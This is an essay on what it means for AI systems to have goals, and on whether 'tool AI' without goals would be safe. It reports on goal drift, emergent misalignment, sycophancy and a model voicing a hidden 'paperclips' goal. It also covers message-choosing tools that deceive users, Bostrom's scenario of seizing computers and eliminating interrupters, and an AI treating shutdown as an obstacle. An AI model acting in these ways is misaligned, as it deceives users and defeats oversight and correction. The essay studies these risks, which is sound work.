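The argument depends on the premise that the written goal governs what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite evidence that language models trained on human approval tell people what they are likely to want to hear. They also mention a model that learned to be helpful and then explained how to steal without getting caught. A language agent relies on a model trained this way to interpret its goal and write its plans. Badly chosen rewards in that training could therefore affect the agent even if its written goal is perfectly clear.

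People can easily misuse an agent whose goal is easy to replace. The philosopher Yum objects that making AI follow its users' goals could do more harm than good, because some users are malicious. Kirk-Giannini replies that the claim about language agents concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI.

### An agent that picks up a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested something close to the prediction about keys. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square in as few steps as possible. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the agent and the goal, and the model answered with one of four directions.

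The researchers used grids of five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six densities of walls, from fully open to maze-like. They made ten grids for each combination and ran the agent ten times on each. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, transposing it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't simply relying on a habit such as moving right.

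When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key to the door and reached the goal in every run. On the same grids without the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on these grids, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

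Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instruction didn't always override this association. That is plausible, but the prompt may also have contributed. It explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door, and stressed that the agent needed the key to open one. A test without this explanation would help separate the two influences.

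The percentages also need careful reading, because a shortest route can run over a key, and a random wrong move in an open grid would go towards the key about half the time. Still, the result counts against the prediction that a language agent will collect only the keys it needs. The written goal controlled most of the agent's behaviour, since the agent ignored the useless key in 83% of runs without a door and nearly always reached the goal. But the instruction alone wasn't enough to predict all its moves.

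### Wrong moves on the right map

An agent may also move the wrong way because it represents the grid incorrectly. To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations. Each probe took activations and the coordinates of a square as input and predicted what was in that square.

A non-linear probe correctly classified up to 75.7% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. The map it recovered often marked several squares around the goal as the goal, and it located walls less reliably. Even in the largest grids, however, its top predictions for the positions of the goal and the agent were less than two steps off on average.

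Arghal and colleagues then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on each recovered map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the recovered map. For example, if the goal is to the agent's right but the recovered map puts it directly above, moving up is a mistake about where the goal is, not a sign that the agent is pursuing something else.

| Density of walls | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the recovered map | Errors that are optimal on the recovered map |
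|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | No errors |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze-like) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The recovered maps explain the smallest share of errors in the densest grids, where the agent made the most errors. Overall, the real grid predicts the agent's moves slightly better than the recovered map does, so the probe has evidently missed some of what the model uses. Because there are only four directions, even a bad map would make some errors look sensible. Arghal and colleagues got a better match by allowing several possible positions for the goal and the agent, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

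A small decoder could also read part of a plan from the model's activations. It predicted the next ten moves all at once, and got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before the model's written reasoning about its move and in 66.5% afterwards. Its best result for getting the first five moves all right was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would achieve about 0.1%, though that is a low standard because real routes aren't random. The overall accuracy of the recovered map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% afterwards. The model seems to keep a broad picture of the grid at first and then concentrate on its next move.

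These results come from the readout test, and the intervention test was less successful. The researchers used activation patching to copy in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. The move changed only when they patched all the layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching every layer at the text of the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't show where inside the network the information is. In Leela, by contrast, patching one square in one layer could make the correct move much less likely.

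Almost everything Arghal and colleagues decoded was a belief about the grid or part of a plan. Knowing where the goal square is doesn't determine whether to go there, and a model told to stay away from it would presumably need much the same map. To find the *preference*, researchers would have to keep the grid the same, change the instruction and look for the activations that differ. So far, we know that the prompt states the preference for the goal square and that the model usually acts on it.

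### Ability and effort

The agent's accuracy fell as the grids became harder, which may reflect limited ability rather than a weaker goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has to pursue the goal it is given.

Suppose a task has two steps, and a model does each correctly 90% of the time when given that step alone. If it applied the same abilities to the whole task, it should succeed about 81% of the time. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, that suggests it isn't fully using those abilities.

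Everitt and colleagues applied their measure to leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, the measure differed from task performance and generalised across tasks.

One could object that combining steps is itself an ability. A model might do each step well but lose track when it has to combine them, and so seem less goal-directed than it is. This is hard to rule out completely, because tests of the separate steps don't measure the ability to combine them. The result still matters for the safety argument, because an agent can have a clear written goal and the abilities it needs, and still fall short for reasons that don't appear in its prompt.

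### Goals that drift during a long task

A written instruction can also lose influence over time. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied agents whose behaviour gradually departed from the goal in their instructions. In some tests, the agents first worked towards an instrumental goal, which is a means to something else, and then had to pursue their main goal under pressure to abandon it. Strongly stressing the goal at the start nearly eliminated drift in a simpler setting, but it wasn't enough when the agents had to switch goals.

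Arike and colleagues conclude that the drifting agents were mainly continuing the pattern of earlier behaviour in the text. The instruction was by then a long way back, but distance alone did not explain the drift. When the researchers replaced the whole first phase with a single message that repeated one token, the agents drifted less. When they instead replaced the agents' own earlier answers with repeated random sentences, drift was higher, and it was worse for agents that had also drifted more in the original test.

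A later study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), found that more recent agents drifted much less. Their task was to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation, and they mostly kept to it under pressure. But when the researchers started them with a record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift.

In such a case, the original goal is still in the prompt, word for word. The record of earlier behaviour is also text, but no sentence in it has to state the new goal. The new goal is inexplicit, like the directive to bring out the queen in some versions of CHESS. An inspector who checked only the instruction would miss it, but might notice from the whole record that the agent had stopped trying to make a profit. Smallville's agents could have the same problem, since their plans draw on memories of their past actions.

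But a more stable goal isn't always safer. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents that resist drift may also resist correction when their goal turns out to be wrong.

### Does the underlying model have goals of its own?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the more worrying possibility that a very advanced language model could develop its own goals. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly served those goals. They think this is unlikely, because the model isn't told that its answers control an agent, and so has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so to pursue a long-term plan it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them.

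The first part of this reply doesn't fit all agents. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, began their prompt by telling GPT-OSS-20B that it was controlling an agent. The second part covers secret plans but not simpler tendencies. A model that tends to go for keys doesn't need to store a plan, because the same weights produce that tendency at every step. A reader of the Alignment Forum version of the essay also asked about attacks on the underlying model. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had worried about such attacks in a related scheme, and the protections he proposed had substantial drawbacks.

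Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a different view in *The Persona Selection Model*, which describes work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In their view, an assistant's goals and preferences are mainly those of a character that the model is simulating. On their account, a language model first learns to predict an enormous range of text. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to model what each of them wants, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Further training then refines one of these, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

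This would explain some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. It didn't express this wish when the training requests asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues suggest that hiding flaws in someone's code is evidence of a malicious character, whereas writing flawed code on request is only evidence of an obedient one.

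In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", but gave it no examples of Pangolin's answers. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The prompt didn't mention German, so the instruction to use it came from the weights.

Some evidence also comes from inside the networks, where researchers have found activation patterns that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. The patterns are active when the model reads about people who have these traits, and adding them to the model's activations makes the Assistant show the traits itself. They pass the intervention test and look like distributed representations that the model uses. But secrecy and sarcasm are ways of behaving rather than outcomes, so these patterns are closer to a character's habits than to a goal.

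A model's written statements about its goals are weaker evidence. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example from discussions of dangerous AI, and then gave an ordinary, harmless answer. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training encouraged this goal, and suggest that the model chose it because it suits a fictional AI. The stated goal seems to have had no influence on that answer, at least.

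Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. On one view, the model only simulates the Assistant, as a computer runs a program, and has no goals of its own. On another, it has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. The evidence about traits shows that persona representations affect behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

### What ChatGPT wants, according to interpretationism

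Interpretationism instead starts from what the agent does, like Dennett's intentional stance. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, it holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. It is closely related to the dispositional account. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), both hold that what matters is how the system is disposed to act, and they differ mainly in emphasis.

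By this standard, the Smallville agent whose backstory included planning a Valentine's Day party is a good candidate for having a desire. Its stored goals influence its plans and which new events it pays attention to. But for an interpretationist, the sentence in the file helps cause the behaviour that the desire explains, and is not itself the desire.

Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defended a version of this view in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants. They compare desires with tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. Likewise, a system really has desires if they are part of the best theory of its behaviour, even if it has no structured internal representations. They would therefore deny that such desires are just a convenient fiction.

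Goldstein and Lederman treat each conversation with ChatGPT as an agent with its own desires. They think it is a mistake to look for one set of desires that belongs to ChatGPT as a whole, since millions of conversations may use the same weights, and the model may argue for a tax in one and against it in another. The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion, though he speaks more cautiously of "quasi-desires". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that the entity we talk to is tied to the memory of a particular conversation, and is neither the abstract model nor the hardware.

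An instruction in a prompt gives a goal only to the agent in that conversation. Tendencies from training should appear across many conversations, so comparing conversations with different prompts is one way to tell prompted goals from trained tendencies.

Drift is a harder case for interpretationists. When a trading agent inherits a record of drift and stops pursuing profit, they have to decide whether its desire has changed or it is failing to act on the desire it had, depending on which explanation predicts its behaviour better. Arike and colleagues' experiments suggest a third possibility, that for some stretches we can predict the agent's behaviour better by assuming it continues the pattern in the text than by attributing any desire to it. An interpretationist could accept this and say the agent has only a weak or intermittent desire for profit.

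Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn from a model's internals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider the methods that match internal states to beliefs and desires too fragile to give the needed results, while Arghal and colleagues consider behaviour alone insufficient. The grid experiments give each side some support. The researchers could read the map but couldn't change the agent's move by patching one layer, which is a reason for caution. But without the map, they could not have suggested that many of the agent's errors came from wrong beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, which seems the better approach.

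### Text, network and tendency

An agent can have several kinds of directive at once, and what people can do about each one depends on where they found it.

| Where researchers have found it | Examples | What someone can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| In the text | The instruction to reach the goal square or to maximise profit | Read it and replace it, then check that the agent complies |
| Distributed in the network | Traits of the Assistant, such as sycophancy or secrecy | Add or remove activation patterns, or train the model further |
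| Known only as a tendency | The attraction to useless keys, and the failure to make full use of abilities | Measure it under varied conditions and look for its cause |

Inherited drift falls between the first and last rows. Its source is in the text, where someone could delete it, but researchers recognise the new aim only from what the agent does. The table leaves out the map of the grid, which is held in the network, because the map represents where the goal is and not a preference for reaching it.

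The bottom row may shrink as methods improve. A tendency to pick up keys must have some basis in the weights, and a better probe might find a pattern behind it. The tendency could also have no single source, as may be true of the maze network's preference for cheese. Until researchers know, an operator can read the prompt to learn what someone asked the agent to do, but has to run tests to learn how reliably the agent will do it.

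## What tool-AI arguments assume about goals

Advocates of tool AI hope to avoid the problem of unreliable goals by building systems that have no goals at all. Their case amounts to a short argument:

- **Danger premise:** Only systems with goals are dangerous in the relevant way.
- **No-goals premise:** This system has no goals.
- **Conclusion:** This system is not dangerous in that way.

Tool-AI arguments are about the danger that a system pursues an outcome people don't want, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. A system without goals can still give wrong answers, and people can misuse its correct ones, but the arguments aren't about those risks.

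The argument is valid only if "goal" means the same thing in both premises, but each account of goals makes one premise easier to defend and the other harder.

| Account of goals | Danger premise | No-goals premise |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Disputable, because a system may steer round obstacles without representing where it is going | Open to inspection, at least in principle |
| Dispositional | Plausible, because resisting people means reaching an outcome despite their efforts to prevent it | A claim about behaviour in all relevant conditions, including untested ones |

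The delivery robot's table has 21 billion lines, and none of them specifies a destination. Yet when the robot's sensors register a blocked corridor, it reaches the laboratory by another one. An inspector who found no destination in the table might conclude that the robot has no goal. If the inspector also assumed that things without goals don't find ways round obstacles, they would wrongly predict that a barrier across the corridor would keep the robot out of the laboratory.

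Each of the inspector's beliefs is reasonable on one account of "goal". The robot has no goal on the representational account, and a system with no goal on the dispositional account doesn't find ways around obstacles. Combining the two beliefs is equivocation, because "goal" means something different in each. To avoid this mistake, an advocate of tool AI has to choose one account and defend both premises on it.

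### A tool with an objective inside it

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user a summary that includes the action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that would score well. Karnofsky thought programmers could build the tool version of any AI in which the calculation is a separate step, as it is in most modern software.

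A tool of this kind contains an explicit objective. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) quotes Karnofsky's sketch of such a program. The program constructs a utility function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest utility. The stored utility function is a goal slot like the goal list in STRIPS, since a new request changes only that function.

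On the representational account, the premise that tools have no goals is doubtful, because an internal state represents the outcome the user wants and guides the program's calculation. Karnofsky nevertheless says that a tool has no "driving utility function" and that describing it as "wanting" something is a category error. His reason is that neither the calculation nor the summary is an instruction to maximise P. The program only works out how someone *could* increase P.

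Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the dispositional account. He also anticipated Shah's point about trivial utility functions, noting that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps' actions, "as to any set of actions". He didn't think this gave the program a goal, or a reason to trick its users.

Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an **oracle**, an AI that answers questions. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either a dangerous agent locked in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful. He thought a tool needs no box because it isn't trying to get out.

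Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would have to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can report this and explain how to collect them. He also suggested that a process for improving a tool could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Both replies restrict what the system *does*, so they support the premise that a tool has no goals, on the account of goals that Karnofsky needs.

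Tool-AI arguments also assume that engineers can see and control the separate steps by which a system chooses an action. Karnofsky guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. Trained networks don't have to keep these steps separate. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the same activations represent a route and score it.

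Karnofsky later came to think it more likely that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he still saw some potential in it. He announced this and other changes of view in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Both seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system works, and reinforcement learning might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools.

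### Choosing a plan or choosing a message

Yudkowsky's main objection is to the last line of Karnofsky's sketch, in which the program reports its result. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The program therefore needs a standard for selecting what to report.

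Each obvious standard for choosing explanations causes trouble. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a program chooses explanations for their accuracy, and a patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the answer accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the program instead chooses explanations for how good their results will be, it may choose a false one that leads people to do what it rates as good. Yudkowsky concludes that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is "just more English", because it doesn't specify a program.

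Suppose a program advises a porter who carries samples to the laboratory, and P is the speed of delivery. The quickest route takes 4 minutes but passes through a cold store, and another takes 6 minutes. If the porter ignores the advice, the delivery takes 10 minutes.

| Message | Chance that the porter follows it | Average delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the 4-minute route, which passes through the cold store" | 50% | 7 minutes |
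| "Take the 6-minute route" | 100% | 6 minutes |
| "Take the 4-minute route" | 90% | 4.6 minutes |

One version of the program scores *plans* by how long they would take if the porter followed them. It prints the best plan in a fixed format that lists every room on the way, so it produces the top message, even though that message leads to the slowest deliveries. Another version scores *messages* by the delivery times they lead to. It produces the bottom message, which doesn't mention the cold store. If porters learned to distrust short messages, this version would choose a different wording.

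Both versions represent the same objective and can only display text. But only the version that scores messages tends to bring about quick deliveries under varied conditions, and it does so by managing what the porter believes. Therefore, only the dispositional account distinguishes the safer program from the more dangerous one.

Karnofsky's description fits the version that scores plans, while Yudkowsky's objection applies mainly to versions that score messages. They disagree partly about whether a very capable tool could remain one that scores plans. A fixed format is enough for a walk through a building, because a list of rooms describes the walk completely. But a plan to cure a disease may have thousands of relevant details, and someone or something has to decide which ones the user sees. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's related warning that a summary may omit the drawback that matters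 most to people, or present a plan in the most attractive light.

According to Gwern, YouTube replaced a recommendation system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the project's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The new system still only recommended videos, and each user still decided what to watch.

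Scoring plans doesn't remove every tendency to influence people either. *Tools versus agents*, a response to the tool proposal, argues that most plans would work better if the AI oversaw them. For example, if a plan would succeed 70% of the time when people carry it out alone, but 90% of the time when they consult the AI every week, the program would recommend the weekly consultations. As *Tools versus agents* puts it, the AI "may have no preferences", but its plans will favour using it again in particular ways.

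This tendency is much milder than hiding the cold store, because users can see that the plan includes weekly consultations and can refuse them, and a good doctor also asks patients to come back. But the example counts against the simple claim that a tool doesn't push events in any direction. Advocates of tool AI need to specify which outcomes matter and how strongly a tool would have to promote them to be dangerous.

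### Plans for carrying out the search

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses tools alongside three other types of AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). Oracles answer questions, genies carry out a command and wait for the next one, and sovereigns act on an open-ended mandate. Bostrom describes a tool as a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour. This definition is about the designers' intentions, so a system could meet it and still behave in a goal-directed way.

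In passages that Gwern quotes, Bostrom imagines programmers who state only what counts as a solution and leave the AI to search for one. Good software may also plan the search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It would select plans likely to find a solution in time. Such a plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt the search.

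The programmers never asked for more computers or fewer people, so reading their success criterion would not reveal the danger. Bostrom concludes that the apparent safety of tool AI "may be illusory". If agent-like behaviour is likely to emerge anyway, he would rather programmers build an agent from the start, because they could then more easily see which criteria determine its output.

The weakest step in this scenario is from finding such a plan to carrying it out. A route planner can carry out a plan to examine northern corridors before southern ones entirely within its own memory, but to acquire another computer, it needs some way to affect the outside world. Karnofsky's restrictions on data collection would remove many such ways, though a program that writes advice can always affect the people who read it.

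Gwern replies that people will have reasons to relax such restrictions. AI systems learn better when they can choose which examples to study, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. Firms that remove the person may therefore outcompete those that don't.

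Gwern's point is a prediction about which systems people will build, and it doesn't show that the tool argument fails for a system that satisfies both premises. But it does make the no-goals premise less secure over time, because a system that has no goals at launch may have them after several rounds of improvement.

### Services that work together

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) objects to the usual picture of advanced AI as a mind inside a rational agent that pursues its utility. Drexler starts from how people develop AI systems and what those systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. *Comprehensive AI services*, a short encyclopaedia entry on the proposal, quotes his description of agents as "a class of service-providing products". On this model, agency is one capability that a service may have, and general intelligence doesn't require it.

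Drexler's model can allow individual services to have goals, whether explicitly represented or implicit in their dispositions. A translation service could explicitly represent a standard for good translations, and some services could be agents. For the model to avoid the danger of one powerful agent, the services *together* must not tend towards some broad outcome that nobody wants. This requirement also concerns dispositions, and checking each service separately wouldn't show that it is met.

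Suppose a laboratory uses three programs to manage its stock of glass vials. One counts the vials each morning, another orders 100 minus the number on the shelf, and a third arranges the delivery. If someone breaks 30 vials, the count falls to 70, the second program orders 30 more, and the third has them delivered. None of the programs can keep the stock at 100 alone, but together they do, despite breakages and theft. They form a negative feedback loop, like the one in a torpedo that corrects its course, even though the programs came from different suppliers.

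Keeping a shelf full is harmless, and Drexler's model doesn't imply that large collections of services would develop dangerous tendencies. The example shows only that a system may have goals even if none of its parts do.

Gwern makes a similar point about Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool. He assumes that Google constantly tests versions on its users and keeps those that increase traffic and advertising revenue. The route program has no goal of increasing revenue, but the program together with the process that selects its versions might tend to increase it. Gwern calls Google Maps a "secret agent" for this reason. The claim that Google Maps has no goals is therefore ambiguous, because "Google Maps" could refer to either system.

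### Scientist AI and forecasts that cause events

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a tool they call "trustworthy and safe by design". It would have a world model that produces theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions. Both would output estimates of their uncertainty. Engineers would train the system to explain human behaviour rather than imitate or please people as current language models often do. Besides helping scientists, it could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

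Scientist AI would have to contain many representations of goals. Bengio and colleagues want it to understand deceptive agents well enough to predict them, which requires representing what those agents are trying to achieve. For instance, if Scientist AI were analysing an AI that was trying to seize control of its own reward, a probe might find that objective in Scientist AI's activations. On the representational account, this wouldn't mean that Scientist AI has the goal, because the state describes another system and needn't guide Scientist AI's own choices. An inspector would have to establish how Scientist AI uses each such representation, which is much harder than checking whether any exist.

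The main safeguards concern the system's influence on the world, so the proposal relies mostly on the dispositional account. Bengio and colleagues mention election predictions that could affect the result. As a numerical example, suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month, but if a respected system published a forecast above 20%, customers would withdraw enough money to raise that chance to 99%.

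Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate once published. But the 99% forecast leaves less uncertainty, so a system rewarded for confident, accurate forecasts would score better by publishing it. The system would then bring about the bank's collapse, even if nothing inside it represented a collapse as desirable.

Bengio and colleagues propose asking for the probability of an event in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. If the probability in that world is 5%, a forecast of 99% would be wrong. They also want to set the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the real world, so that training doesn't reward the system for making events easier to predict. A second copy of the system could withhold answers that would influence the world in unethical ways.

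These measures address the right problem because they remove a reason for outputs to depend on their effects. The remaining difficulty is showing that a trained network has the intended properties. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training objective has a single optimal solution and that more computing power makes the system more likely to come close to it. A real network would still only approximate this solution. Its errors might be random and harmless, or they might favour certain outcomes, and the existence of a safe optimum doesn't determine which kind occurs.

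Even if Scientist AI itself has no goals, some systems built with it would. An agent that uses it as a guardrail still acts, and the guardrail determines which of its actions go ahead. The combination could well be safer than the agent alone, but it would still have goals.

### LeCun's fixed objective

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, takes almost the opposite approach. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he outlines an agent that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses those that minimise a cost. Part of this cost is built in, and training can't change it. Another part is learned and estimates the future built-in cost. LeCun calls such systems **objective-driven** and has proposed including guardrails in the objective, such as a high cost for moving dangerously close to people.

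LeCun's agent is meant to have a goal on both accounts. If it is safe, that is because people wrote its objective, know what it contains, and can rely on the agent to choose actions by it. A representational version of the tool argument would treat an explicit objective as the warning sign, but LeCun thinks it makes the system controllable. Bostrom similarly prefers agents whose criteria are visible.

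Being able to read a system's objective is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the system's behaviour will follow it. Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 10 whenever it passes within a metre of a person, and its learned vision system fails to notice people in white coats against white walls. The robot predicts a penalty of 0 for passing close to such a person and drives by at full speed. Nobody has changed its objective, and an inspector who read it would find nothing wrong.

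The objective itself may also be wrong. Karnofsky preferred tools partly because he distrusted written objectives. Even if the makers of an extremely powerful AI believed they had an airtight argument that its utility function was friendly, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He admitted that this number was an intuition and that he had no tight argument for it. LeCun's design is most convincing where designers can state the objective completely, test the learned parts thoroughly and correct mistakes before they become serious.

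LeCun's argument doesn't depend on the premise that AI systems have no goals, so the equivocation doesn't affect it. But he too needs to know what a partly trained system will do in untested conditions.

### What would show that a trained system has no goals?

The source code of a hand-written program can be strong evidence of whether it represents a goal. An engineer can read all of the table robot's instructions and confirm that none refers to a destination. Researchers could look for goal representations in a trained network with probes and interventions, as they have done with game-playing networks. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* argues that such tests help clarify when describing a system as an agent is justified.

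Researchers didn't find a representation of the maze network's preference for cheese, but this doesn't show that there is none. To rule out a goal representation, they would need a sufficiently complete explanation of a network's behaviour. Even Taufeeque and colleagues' detailed account of the Sokoban network left some channels unexplained.

Behavioural tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose testers ask a system 3,000 questions and find no attempt to influence the user. If the questions are a random sample of those that users will ask, the testers can be 95% confident that such attempts occur in fewer than about 0.1% of answers. At a million questions a day, there could still be almost 1,000 attempts daily. If a request that occurs once in a million questions triggered the behaviour, there would be a 99.7% chance that the test didn't include it. The calculation also doesn't cover situations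 that arise only after people start to use the system, and Bellot and colleagues' results suggest that past behaviour may reveal little about how the system would act in them.

A system's training also provides some evidence. A system trained only to predict a fixed dataset has never been rewarded for changing the world, so it is less likely to have learned to. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. *Tools versus agents* adds that developers might need to give a powerful AI goals at some stage during development, and would then have to be sure they had removed them.

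None of this evidence can prove that a large trained network has no goals, though several kinds together could make it reasonable to believe this for a particular use. Anyone who argues that a system is safe because it has no goals should bear the burden of proof, since a search for a goal could also fail because the goal is hard to find. How much evidence they need depends on what the system can affect. They need far more for a system that writes plans for a government than for a classifier that sorts holiday photographs into ten albums, which has so few possible outputs that it could hardly influence anything.

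### Keeping one meaning of "goal"

The most defensible version of the tool argument uses the dispositional account throughout and limits its claims to a particular use:

- **Danger premise:** In a given use, a system can do harm by pursuing an outcome only if it tends to bring about outcomes beyond giving its answers.
- **No-goals premise:** In the conditions of this use, this system has no such tendency to any significant degree.
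- **Conclusion:** In this use, the system is not dangerous in that way.

The porter's program shows how engineers could support the no-goals premise. Suppose they show that the version that scores plans never uses information about how porters react, keeps no record of earlier deliveries and always lists every room. The process that selects the message then cannot adapt it to the porter. Testers can confirm this by changing the porter's habits. If the chance that the porter walks through the cold store falls from 50% to 10%, the version that scores plans should produce the same message, while the version that scores messages may change its wording.

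Inspection is important in this argument because the engineers want to know whether the effects of an output can influence which output the system selects. Knowing this helps them predict behaviour in conditions they haven't tested. They aren't looking for a state that represents a goal, since both versions of the program have one. Shimi also recommended using internal structure as evidence about what a system would do.

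Bengio and colleagues' safeguards are meant to provide similar support for a much more capable system. This is harder because a network that has learned about people from its data already contains information about how they react. Engineers can't leave this information out, as they can with the porter's program, so they have to show that it doesn't affect the choice of answers in the wrong way.

The conclusion also stops applying when the system or its use changes. Suppose the building's managers start retraining the porter's program every month and keep whichever version led to the fastest deliveries. The porter would see the same screen, and the program would still only give advice. But after enough months, the managers might have selected a version that doesn't mention the cold store, and the engineers' original evidence would no longer apply to it.

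## Whether a system without a goal representation can be dangerously goal-directed

The porter's program could end up hiding the cold store even though no part of it represents hiding anything. Misleading a porter is a small harm, but people who worry about advanced AI are thinking of systems that work around barriers, resist interruption, and gather money, computers or other resources that people need.

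Whether a system harms people depends on what it does, and a system could arguably work round barriers, resist interruption and gather resources without representing a goal. These tendencies appear when conditions change, so they are dispositions, and a system can have a disposition without a represented goal. For example, the robot with 21 billion lines finds its way round blocked corridors, and algae take up nutrients and shade out other plants without representing a pond full of algae.

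The claim about harm seems right, as long as "what it does" includes what the system would do in situations that haven't arisen. The rest of the argument is less certain. Nobody can write a table covering every situation a flexible system meets, so practical systems may need to represent their goals. Some harmful conduct, such as pretending to obey as part of a long plan, may also require more than a disposition.

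### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares defends a version of this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. This is the dispositional account, with both plasticity and persistence, and Soares makes no claim about internal states. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky: nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might begin to describe it as having a goal, whatever mechanism was responsible.

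Soares replied to people who found it reassuring that language models didn't seem to want much. He said that the models of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two facts were more or less the same. A long project runs into surprises, and to finish it, a system has to return to the same target after each one, which is what he means by wanting. He calls the connection almost tautological, though he admits that his account is vague.

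Soares adds, with even less argument, that the target need not be the one people trained the system to pursue. Early humans wanted things like good meals and admiring friends, but an observer might have concluded that they wanted to maximise their number of descendants. The difference became clear when humans invented birth control. He concludes that an AI that is very good at overcoming obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

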